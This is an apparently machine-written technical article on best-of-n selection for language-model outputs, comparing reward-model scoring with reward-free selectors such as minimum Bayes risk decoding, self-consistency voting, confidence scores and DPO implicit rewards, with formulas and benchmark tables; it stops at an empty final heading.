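# Best-of-n selection without a large reward model, and regularised variants of best-of-n

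## What best-of-n sampling is and what a reward model does in it

Best-of-n sampling improves the text a language model produces without changing the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Researchers mostly study it as a way to align models, which here means making their answers fit what people want. People also use it in mathematics and programming, where the score can measure correctness instead of preference (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use their extra computation for related techniques.

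The scoring program is usually a reward model, which is a second language model trained on human judgements to output a single number for a prompt and a response. It is often as large as the model that generates the responses. Building a reward model takes far more work than running the selection, and the accuracy of its scores limits how good the selection can be.

### From human comparisons to a score

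A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

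The subscript marks the reference model, from which best-of-n draws its candidates. The draws are random, so the same prompt gives responses of different quality, and best-of-n depends entirely on that variation. A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. In a typical set-up, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) draws eight responses per prompt at temperature 0.8.

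Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and record which one they prefer. Lambert argues that choosing between two answers is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training usually uses only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be wrong, because when both are wrong the annotator picks the less wrong one.

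To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean annotators are equally likely to choose either response. A lead of one point means they choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. To fit the scores, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. They then train the whole model to minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded pairs.

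This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so a score means nothing by itself, and there is no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. A more serious limit is that a single number has to represent everything people care about in a text. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the unknown ground-truth reward that underlies the annotators' choices from the reward model, which is a proxy for it. They define the proxy's accuracy as the share of response pairs that both functions rank the same way.

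The best-known use of a reward model is to retrain the language model with it, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training looks for a new distribution π over responses that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

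The second term penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new model than under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities, and the constant β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. The objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In practice, training only approximates this solution, and it permanently changes the model's weights.

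### The algorithm

Best-of-n uses the same reward model and leaves the weights alone:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt x independently from the reference model.
2. Compute the score r(x, y) of each response.
3. Find the candidate with the highest score.
4. Return that candidate and discard the others.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is ordinary sampling. Papers often use best-of-n as a baseline against RLHF, but *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats it as a way of using more computation when answering, since the generating model is unchanged.

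Step 3 uses only the order of the scores, so dividing every score by a thousand would not change which candidate is selected. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model which ranks every pair correctly can still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained is likely to write. For best-of-n, the reward model only has to give the right candidate the highest score, but it has to do so on the prompts users send and among the responses this particular reference model writes. A published accuracy figure, measured on other prompts and other models' responses, may be a poor guide to whether it does.

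### How far selection moves the output

The output distribution of best-of-n has an exact formula. For a given response to a prompt, let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher. The median response has u = 0.5, and the top 1% begins at u = 0.99. The best of n candidates ranks at or below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability uⁿ. If ties are negligible, best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the median response becomes about two thousand times rarer, and the best response becomes sixteen times more common.

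No response ever becomes more than n times as likely as it was. This ceiling holds for any rule that returns one of n samples, whatever its scorer, because the rule can only return what the model drew, and n draws give a response at most n times the chance of one draw. So no such rule can move the output by more than log n nats. For best-of-n the average of the logarithm comes out a little lower, at

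$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The usual measure of benefit is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the selected response beats one fresh sample from the reference model, with ties counting half. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). If best-of-n gets n responses and the opponent gets one, the top scorer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so best-of-n has it with probability n/(n + 1).

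| n | KL divergence at most (nats) | Win rate at most | Chance that the returned response is in the top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 15% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% | 72% |

(The last column assumes negligible ties.) Going from 16 to 128 candidates takes eight times as many samples and adds only five percentage points to the win rate. The last column shows that a large n also pushes the output into the far tail of the score distribution, which the win rate barely reflects.

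Papers from 2020 onwards treated the KL formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two responses with equal probability, where one response scores higher than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better response almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate against a fresh sample levels off at 75%, because half the time that sample is the same good response, and a tie counts as half a win.

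The size of the formula's error depends on the prompt. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is tiny for long free-form answers and moderate n. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer each time, the formula is loose even at n of about 20. Studies that relied on the formula overstated how far best-of-n drifts from the base model, so its real trade-off is no worse than they reported.

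The win rates in the table need more caution because they are computed with the same scorer that selects the responses. If that scorer assigned random numbers unrelated to quality, best-of-16 would still beat a fresh sample 94.1% of the time by those numbers, but only 50% of the time according to any other judge. The n/(n+1) win rate follows from taking the maximum of n scores, so it doesn't show whether the responses improved. Showing that requires a different judge, such as people or a stronger reward model that wasn't used in the selection.

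### Best-of-n as a near-optimal trade

Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate against the reference model that any distribution can achieve at the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the optimal distribution. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is again the response's place in the score order and the permitted divergence fixes c. This is the RLHF solution with the raw score replaced by its rank. Best-of-n uses the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead. The gap in win rate is widest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons with a divergence of 0.19 nats, and solving the paper's equations at that divergence gives an optimum of about 67.6%.

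*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In simulations with random distributions over more than a thousand symbols, the KL divergence between the two solutions stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000.

The theorem of Gui and colleagues rests on the strong assumption that a single function, which they call the ground truth, both picks the candidate and decides which response wins. They also assume continuous scores without ties, a mild simplification given how many responses a model can write. In their experiments, an off-the-shelf reward model likewise served as the ground truth, after they used it to relabel the human preference data. They establish that best-of-n is an efficient way to raise the score it selects on. When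 that score is only a proxy, the same efficiency can lower real quality (over-optimisation), and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that a larger n may make this more likely.

The KL divergence is also a proxy, for the goal of leaving the model otherwise unchanged, and Gui and colleagues found that it can miss obvious changes. Some of the models they trained by other methods wrote responses nearly twice as long as the original model's, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this difference. Best-of-n kept the length close to the original. However, it requires n samples for every answer, so they also trained a model to imitate it.

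### Why do without the large reward model

Lambert puts the cost of collecting preference data well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, as a smaller one. Teams can expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. The comparisons should also use responses from the current family of models, because each family writes in its own way and old data becomes less useful when the generator changes. Many teams new to the field skip human data and use judgements from other models or a ready-made reward model.

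Training the reward model also takes compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that good reward models need resources similar to those of base language models. That seems right if one includes the pretrained model on which the reward model builds. But the fitting itself is short, and Lambert reports that one pass over the comparisons is common practice.

Running the reward model adds to the memory and computation required. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the generator has seven billion parameters, and the two public reward models that score the selected responses have eight billion and seventy billion. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, the larger reward model needs about 70 gigabytes for its weights, compared with about 14 for the generator at the usual two bytes. Each candidate also needs its own pass through the reward model. This is much faster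 than generating the response, because the model can process all the tokens at once, so memory is often a harder constraint than scoring time.

Preferences also change, and Lambert points out that they can shift even while an annotator works through a long series of examples. A fitted reward model reflects only the judgements that particular people made at a particular time. An operator who wants shorter answers, or has a new rule about medical advice, must collect new comparisons and fit the model again.

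Some of these arguments are weaker when a team can download a public reward model, because it then doesn't have to collect data or train the model itself. The team still needs memory to hold the model and compute to score each candidate response, and the model's annotators may have had different preferences from the team's users. A public reward model may still be a good choice for a team with enough memory and users whose preferences are typical.

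### Three meanings of "reward-model-free"

The phrase "without a large reward model" covers methods that save different things. In the strictest sense, the scorer uses no preference information. It may pick the candidate that most resembles the others, which is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, or the candidate in which the model has the most confidence. The candidates can still reflect human preferences, because the reference model may have learned from them. Gui and colleagues, for instance, trained their reference model on the responses that annotators had preferred.

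In a looser sense, the scorer takes its preference information from existing language models. If a developer has tuned a model on preferences and kept the untuned version, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to a response can serve as its score. This works because the RLHF solution above can be rearranged to show that r(x,y) equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A general-purpose chat model can also judge the candidates. Both methods avoid collecting new comparisons but rely on ones that someone already paid for, and they may not save memory, since the judge may be larger than the reward model it replaces.

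In other papers, "without a large reward model" means only that the scorer is far smaller than the generator. A classifier with a few million parameters, trained on labelled responses, differs from a large reward model only in size. It saves memory and scoring time but still needs labels.

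## Choosing the response most like the others, or the one the model is surest of

Scorers that use no preference data either compare each candidate with the others or use the probabilities the model computed while writing it. Both kinds help in mathematics and programming. Few studies have tested whether they pick the open-ended responses people prefer, and the results there are weaker.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

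Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding came from speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers were using it by the early 2000s. It treats the model's own samples as a stand-in for the unknown right answer. The risk of returning a response is its average dissimilarity to those samples, and the method returns the candidate with the lowest risk. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, apply it to chat responses in four steps:

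1. Draw n candidates from the reference model.
2. Convert each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Average each candidate's similarities and return the candidate with the highest average.

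As a formula, with e(y) for the embedding of response y,

$$y_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}\cos\big(e(y),e(y')\big),$$

where both y and y′ range over the n candidates.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the model writes four candidates. A, B and C recommend about ten minutes in different words, and D recommends six. The similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

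| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.775 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.625 |

The method returns B. Each candidate's similarity to itself adds the same amount to every average, so including it doesn't change the ranking. The majority is right here. If the question had been about a soft yolk and the model had written the same four responses, the table would be the same, so the method would still return B, which would be wrong.

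If every embedding is scaled to length one and m is the average of all n embeddings, a candidate's average cosine similarity is the dot product of its embedding with m. MBR decoding therefore returns the candidate whose embedding is closest in direction to m. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that m, rescaled to length one, would be the best possible answer if one could return any point in the embedding space. Nobody can reliably turn an arbitrary point back into text, so MBR decoding returns the nearest candidate instead.

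The most central response is usually not the one the model considers most probable. Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found only a weak correlation between a response's MBR score and its log-probability. This makes sense because there may be hundreds of ways to word the same advice, each improbable by itself. MBR decoding adds up the support for all these wordings, whereas a search for the single most probable text considers each wording separately.

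### Votes, clusters and asking the model

Instead of cosine similarity, MBR decoding can use a similarity of 1 when two candidates give the same final answer and 0 otherwise. A candidate's average is then the share of candidates that agree with it, and MBR decoding becomes a majority vote. Researchers call this vote self-consistency, and *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) describes it as this special case of MBR decoding. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 the same way. The vote requires a short final answer that a program can extract and compare, so it doesn't work for essays or advice.

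Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, look for a closer equivalent of the vote for longer texts. They embed the candidates and repeatedly merge the most similar groups into clusters, using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are to choose where to stop. They then return the candidate nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

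Clustering and MBR decoding can choose different responses when the candidates fall into two groups. Suppose 60 candidates recommend one approach and 40 recommend another. The average embedding lies between the two groups, so MBR decoding may favour a vague candidate that mentions both approaches. Clustering returns a typical member of the larger group, as a vote would.

Universal self-consistency uses the language model itself, instead of embeddings, to compare the candidates. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the candidates into one prompt and instruct the model to select the one most consistent with the rest. In one of their examples, the question calls for a list of names, and every candidate gives a different list. The model picks the candidate whose names appear most often in the others.

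Here the model judges agreement between candidates instead of their quality, which Chen and colleagues expected to be easier. Shuffling the order of the candidates made little difference to their results, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell when they went from 8 candidates to 16. They suggest that long prompts and the model's poor counting caused the drop, and recommend about eight candidates.

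### Measuring the model's confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a response that gets stuck in a loop scores highly. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that this measure favoured responses that never reached an answer.

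Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the whole probability distribution at each step and not just the probability of the token that the sampler drew. For a response of T tokens, and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty}(y)=-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

This is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every token probability 1/V, and the model's distribution, averaged over the positions in the response. It is zero if the model's distribution is uniform and grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. The generator computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

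The divergence is measured from the uniform distribution to the model's, so every token in the vocabulary has equal weight and the thousands of unlikely tokens dominate the sum. Self-certainty therefore mostly measures how low the probabilities of those tokens are, and hardly measures whether one token is much more likely than the others.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, is the more common measure of uncertainty, and it weights each token by its probability. A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the difference:

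| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

The second row is the most certain by entropy, but the most certain by self-certainty is the third, where the two leading tokens are almost equally likely.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate by the median entropy of the tokens towards its end, where the answer usually is. The length of this closing stretch depends on the length and uncertainty of the whole set of candidates. Using the median keeps a few erratic tokens, such as punctuation, from affecting the score. The method, called Intrinsic Selection, returns the candidate with the lowest median.

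### Results on mathematics and code

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from problems with checkable answers. Ontalvilla and colleagues compared several of them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using two eight-billion-parameter generators. The table gives the percentage of problems each rule got right.

| Selection rule | Llama 3.1 8B, n = 16 | Llama 3.1 8B, n = 256 | Qwen 3 8B, n = 16 | Qwen 3 8B, n = 256 |
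|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.8 | 52.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Nearest to the overall centre | 61.4 | 63.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Centre of the largest cluster | 61.9 | 63.9 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Universal self-consistency | 60.0 | – | 88.3 (n = 8) | – |
| Self-certainty | 55.0 | 51.7 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Majority vote on final answers | 67.3 | 71.9 | 90.2 | 91.2 (n = 128) |
| Farthest from the overall centre | 40.1 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

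(The gaps for universal self-consistency are sample sizes at which the candidates no longer fitted into the prompt.)

The second row is in effect MBR decoding with cosine similarity. With Llama it does as well as clustering, but with Qwen at n = 256 it gains less than one point over random choice, while clustering gains more than five. Ontalvilla and colleagues describe the two rules as nearly equivalent, which fits only the Llama results. In the last row, the response farthest from the centre of 256 Llama candidates is right only 30% of the time, so a response's position among the others carries information about its correctness.

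The plain vote on final answers still beats every other rule at these sample sizes. Embeddings of whole solutions also reflect wording and the order of the steps, which have little to do with whether the answer is right. When Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded only the final answers, clustering came much closer to the vote.

The embedding model has eight billion parameters, as many as the generators, so the method as tested saves no memory over a reward model of that size. EmbeddingGemma, a far smaller embedding model, did slightly better than the large one with Llama (65.1% at n = 256) and slightly worse with Qwen (88.4%). Using the generator's own internal state at the last token requires no second model, but this reached only 86.2% with Qwen at n = 256.

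Self-certainty has mixed results. With Llama on MATH500, its accuracy peaked at 16 candidates and was below that of random choice at 256. Kang and colleagues had found that accuracy rose steadily with the same model on the larger MATH test set, from 54.6% at 8 candidates to 56.7% at 64. They discarded candidates without a readable final answer before selecting, which may explain part of the difference.

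Across Kang and colleagues' four benchmarks of mathematics and code reasoning, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty scored 52.7% on average, compared with 47.9% for taking the first readable answer and 56.2% for a majority vote. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident candidates raised the majority vote's score only to 56.5%. Kang and colleagues also report that self-certainty generalises to open-ended tasks, but the task they used is writing programs, which a computer can test.

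Intrinsic Selection is nearly as accurate as majority voting overall. Giannone and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sets of competition mathematics, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming benchmark. On average, a single sample was right 38.8% of the time, Intrinsic Selection 44.1% and majority voting 46.0%. Majority voting did better on three sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and Intrinsic Selection did better on the other four benchmarks. At least one of 32 candidates was right 66.8% of the time, so majority voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over a single sample.

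In another test, a model generated computer-aided designs from images, and Intrinsic Selection raised the average overlap with the target shape from 0.41 to 0.45. Voting does not work for this task because two designs rarely match exactly.

### Results on open-ended responses

Summarisation is closer to ordinary chat, because a text has many acceptable summaries. The usual score, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. On news articles, clustering 256 candidates raised this score by only 0.8 points with Llama and 0.4 with Qwen, and universal self-consistency did slightly worse than random choice in nearly every setting.

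Chen and colleagues had better results with a larger model, PaLM 2-L. On long government reports, universal self-consistency scored 40.2 for word overlap, against 38.5 for random choice. When they asked the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the score rose to 42.4, so on this task the most typical candidate was not the best one available, even by this crude measure.

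Universal self-consistency also raised PaLM 2-L's share of truthful answers from 62.9% to 67.7% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The answers are free-form, but the score measures correctness more than preference. None of these experiments covers dialogue, which Ontalvilla and colleagues list among the areas that still need testing.

Giannone and colleagues tested Intrinsic Selection on an open-ended task. On 100 difficult health questions from HealthBench-Hard, a judge model marked each response against criteria written by experts. Intrinsic Selection scored 1.5% lower than a single random sample. They attribute this to responses that are confident throughout but omit things the criteria require, such as a warning or a question about the patient's history. The difference is small, but it suggests that the gains in mathematics do not carry over.

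#### The AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed

The most detailed comparison with best-of-n uses a test bed that Jinnai and colleagues built and that *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) extended. The reference model is Mistral 7B SFT β, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example conversations but not on preference comparisons. It generates 128 responses of at most 256 tokens to each prompt, at temperature 1.0. It samples each token from only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

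The prompts come from two public datasets. AlpacaFarm supplies 805 general instructions, and Anthropic's hh-rlhf supplies 1,000 prompts each from its Helpfulness and Harmlessness parts. Methods with an adjustable setting, which MBR decoding lacks, are tuned on another 1,000 training prompts from each of the three sets.

Best-of-n selects a response using one of five proxy reward models. A sixth reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, provides the gold scores that decide which response wins. Each table cell gives the win rate of MBR decoding against best-of-n, followed by the win rate of a randomly chosen candidate against best-of-n, both in per cent. The number in brackets is the rank correlation between the proxy's scores and the gold scores.

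| Proxy used by best-of-n | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 36.0 / 20.5 (0.39) | 41.4 / 23.6 (0.39) | 40.8 / 26.7 (0.37) |
| SHP-Large | 42.8 / 30.3 (0.29) | 39.2 / 23.7 (0.38) | 57.4 / 52.7 (0.09) |
| SHP-XL | 40.8 / 29.4 (0.35) | 33.2 / 15.1 (0.50) | 50.7 / 46.3 (0.14) |
| PairRM | 39.1 / 27.1 (0.33) | 40.0 / 23.3 (0.34) | 42.7 / 28.0 (0.36) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 13.0 / 3.0 (0.62) | 6.1 / 0.8 (0.75) | 14.8 / 7.1 (0.60) |

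MBR decoding doesn't use the proxy, so its responses are the same in every row of a column, and only the best-of-n responses it is compared with change. On AlpacaFarm, it wins 36.0% to 42.8% of comparisons when best-of-n uses one of the four weaker proxies, and 13.0% when best-of-n uses RM-Mistral-7B. None of the weaker proxies is a large model. Two of them, OASST and PairRM, have roughly 0.4 billion parameters each, and best-of-n with either one beats MBR decoding on all three sets of prompts.

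MBR decoding's one clear win over best-of-n, 57.4% on Harmlessness when best-of-n uses SHP-Large, is due in large part to how poorly SHP-Large does on those prompts. Its scores have almost no correlation with the gold score (0.09), and even a randomly chosen candidate beats best-of-n there, with a win rate of 52.7%. But MBR decoding has a higher win rate than random choice in all fifteen cells, by between 4 and 18 points. This suggests that typical responses are better than random ones by the gold score, but usually worse than the responses that even a mediocre reward model scores highest.

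The gold score is the output of a reward model, and Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable. Eurus-RM-7B and RM-Mistral-7B are also both derived from the same base model, Mistral 7B, so they may share some biases that people don't have, which would exaggerate the advantage of best-of-n in the bottom row.

#### A direct test on instruction following

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested MBR decoding with several similarity measures on five Llama chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 30 candidates per prompt at temperature 0.3 and used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, as the baseline. GPT-4o compared each response with one from GPT-4 on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and the win rates are corrected for length.

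MBR decoding lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points when it used an embedding model to measure similarity. Two older measures raised the win rate for all five models. ROUGE-1, used here to count the words that two candidates share, raised the average by 1.3 points, and BERTScore, which compares the candidates' tokens in context, raised it by 1.5.

Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models miss the finer differences between responses to the same prompt because they learn to tell passages apart at a high level. Selecting by embedding similarity also tended to favour longer responses. The largest gain, 3.6 points, came from a method outside this preference-free group, which measured similarity with a seven-billion-parameter judge model trained to grade one response against another.

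The lower temperature is a likely reason that these gains are small while the advantage over random choice in the test bed was clear. At 1.0, a model without preference training writes many poor responses, and choosing a central one avoids them. The Llama models had already learned to follow instructions, and at 0.3 their candidates are more alike, so there are fewer bad ones to avoid. Greedy decoding is also a stronger baseline than a random draw at temperature 1.0.

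### When the typical response is the preferred one

Choosing the most typical response works well when there are far fewer right answers than wrong ones. In arithmetic, correct solutions all end in the same number while incorrect ones end in many different numbers, so the most common answer is probably right even if most of the candidates are wrong. The same reasoning applies to facts within a longer answer, where a date that appears in nine out of ten candidates is more credible than one that appears in a single candidate.

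The response people prefer is often an unusual one. The best explanation of a difficult idea may use an example that only one candidate in a hundred contains, and the funniest joke is unlikely to be the most common one. MBR decoding discards such responses along with the bad outliers because they are far from the centre of the samples. Taking more samples doesn't help, since a larger n only locates the centre more precisely, whereas best-of-n with an accurate scorer keeps finding better responses as n grows.

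Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put a bound on what the method can lose. They suppose that the ideal response is the one most similar, on average, to what people would write in reply to the prompt. If similarity is the dot product of d-dimensional embeddings and lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen response falls short of the ideal by at most

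$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}+\tfrac{36}{n}\sqrt{d\log d}+2\,W(P_{\text{human}},P_{\text{model}}).$$

The first two terms come from having only n samples, and they shrink as n grows. The third is twice the Wasserstein distance between what people write and what the model writes, which measures how far one would have to move the model's distribution to turn it into the human one. This term doesn't depend on n, so the bound never falls below it.

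The bound is useful mainly for its form, because with the test bed's 768-dimensional embeddings its second term alone is about 20 at n = 128, and no shortfall can exceed 1. The definition of the ideal also matters, because even a model that wrote exactly as people do would lead MBR decoding to the most typical human response, and people may prefer a better one. The typical response is closer to what people prefer if the model has already learned from responses that people preferred.

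The third term also covers errors that the samples share. Voting relies on mistakes differing from one another, but all the samples come from the same model and can repeat the same misconception. Suppose 30% of them give the right answer, 40% give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other wrong answers. A single random sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

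Confidence scores have the same weakness, since a model can be just as sure of a misconception as of a fact.

Something like this may happen on problems that are very hard for the model. Giannone and colleagues looked at the hardest quarter of each year's AIME problems, with 16 samples per problem. For 2026, a single sample was right 5.6% of the time and a majority vote only 3.6%. The vote was ahead in the other two years, with 21.4% against 17.0% for 2024 and 10.7% against 4.9% for 2025. These figures are noisy, because a quarter of the AIME is only seven or eight problems a year. A scorer that rates each candidate separately can pick a right answer that appears only once among the sixteen, which a majority vote almost never does.

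## Scoring with likelihood ratios and small trained scorers

Scoring by agreement or confidence favours responses that are typical of the model, but people often prefer an unusual one. A scorer needs information from outside the samples to recognise such a response. This information can come from a pair of language models, one tuned on preferences and one not, or from a small network trained on labelled responses.

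### The reward inside a tuned model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It starts from the RLHF objective, which for a single prompt x one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

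The expression under π on the right is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). Its first term is the same whatever π is, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible model. Taking logarithms in its definition and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

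$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every candidate for that prompt and doesn't affect their ranking. The factor β is positive, so it doesn't change the ranking either. Best-of-n can therefore rank candidates using only the logarithm of the ratio, which researchers call the implicit reward.

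The same cancellation makes DPO training possible. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the usual reward-model loss turns into

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where annotators chose response y_c and rejected y_r. Minimising this loss changes the language model directly, and the tuned model and its untuned version together then form a scorer.

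To score a candidate, one runs both models over the prompt and the response, adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under each model, and subtracts. Suppose two candidates come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Log-probability, tuned model | Log-probability, untuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | −64 | +4 |
| B | −45 | −44 | −1 |

B is far more probable under both models, perhaps only because it is shorter. But tuning multiplied A's probability by about 55 and cut B's by almost two thirds, so A has the higher likelihood ratio and is selected.

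The equation for r is exact only if training reaches the optimum, which it doesn't in practice. The ratio measures whatever the tuning changed, which may include unintended effects such as a bias towards longer answers.

A team that has a tuned model as large as its generator could generate from the tuned model instead of using it to score responses. The implicit reward is more useful when the team has no tuned model that large, or when it wants to choose among the tuned model's own responses.

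### Examples in the prompt instead of tuning

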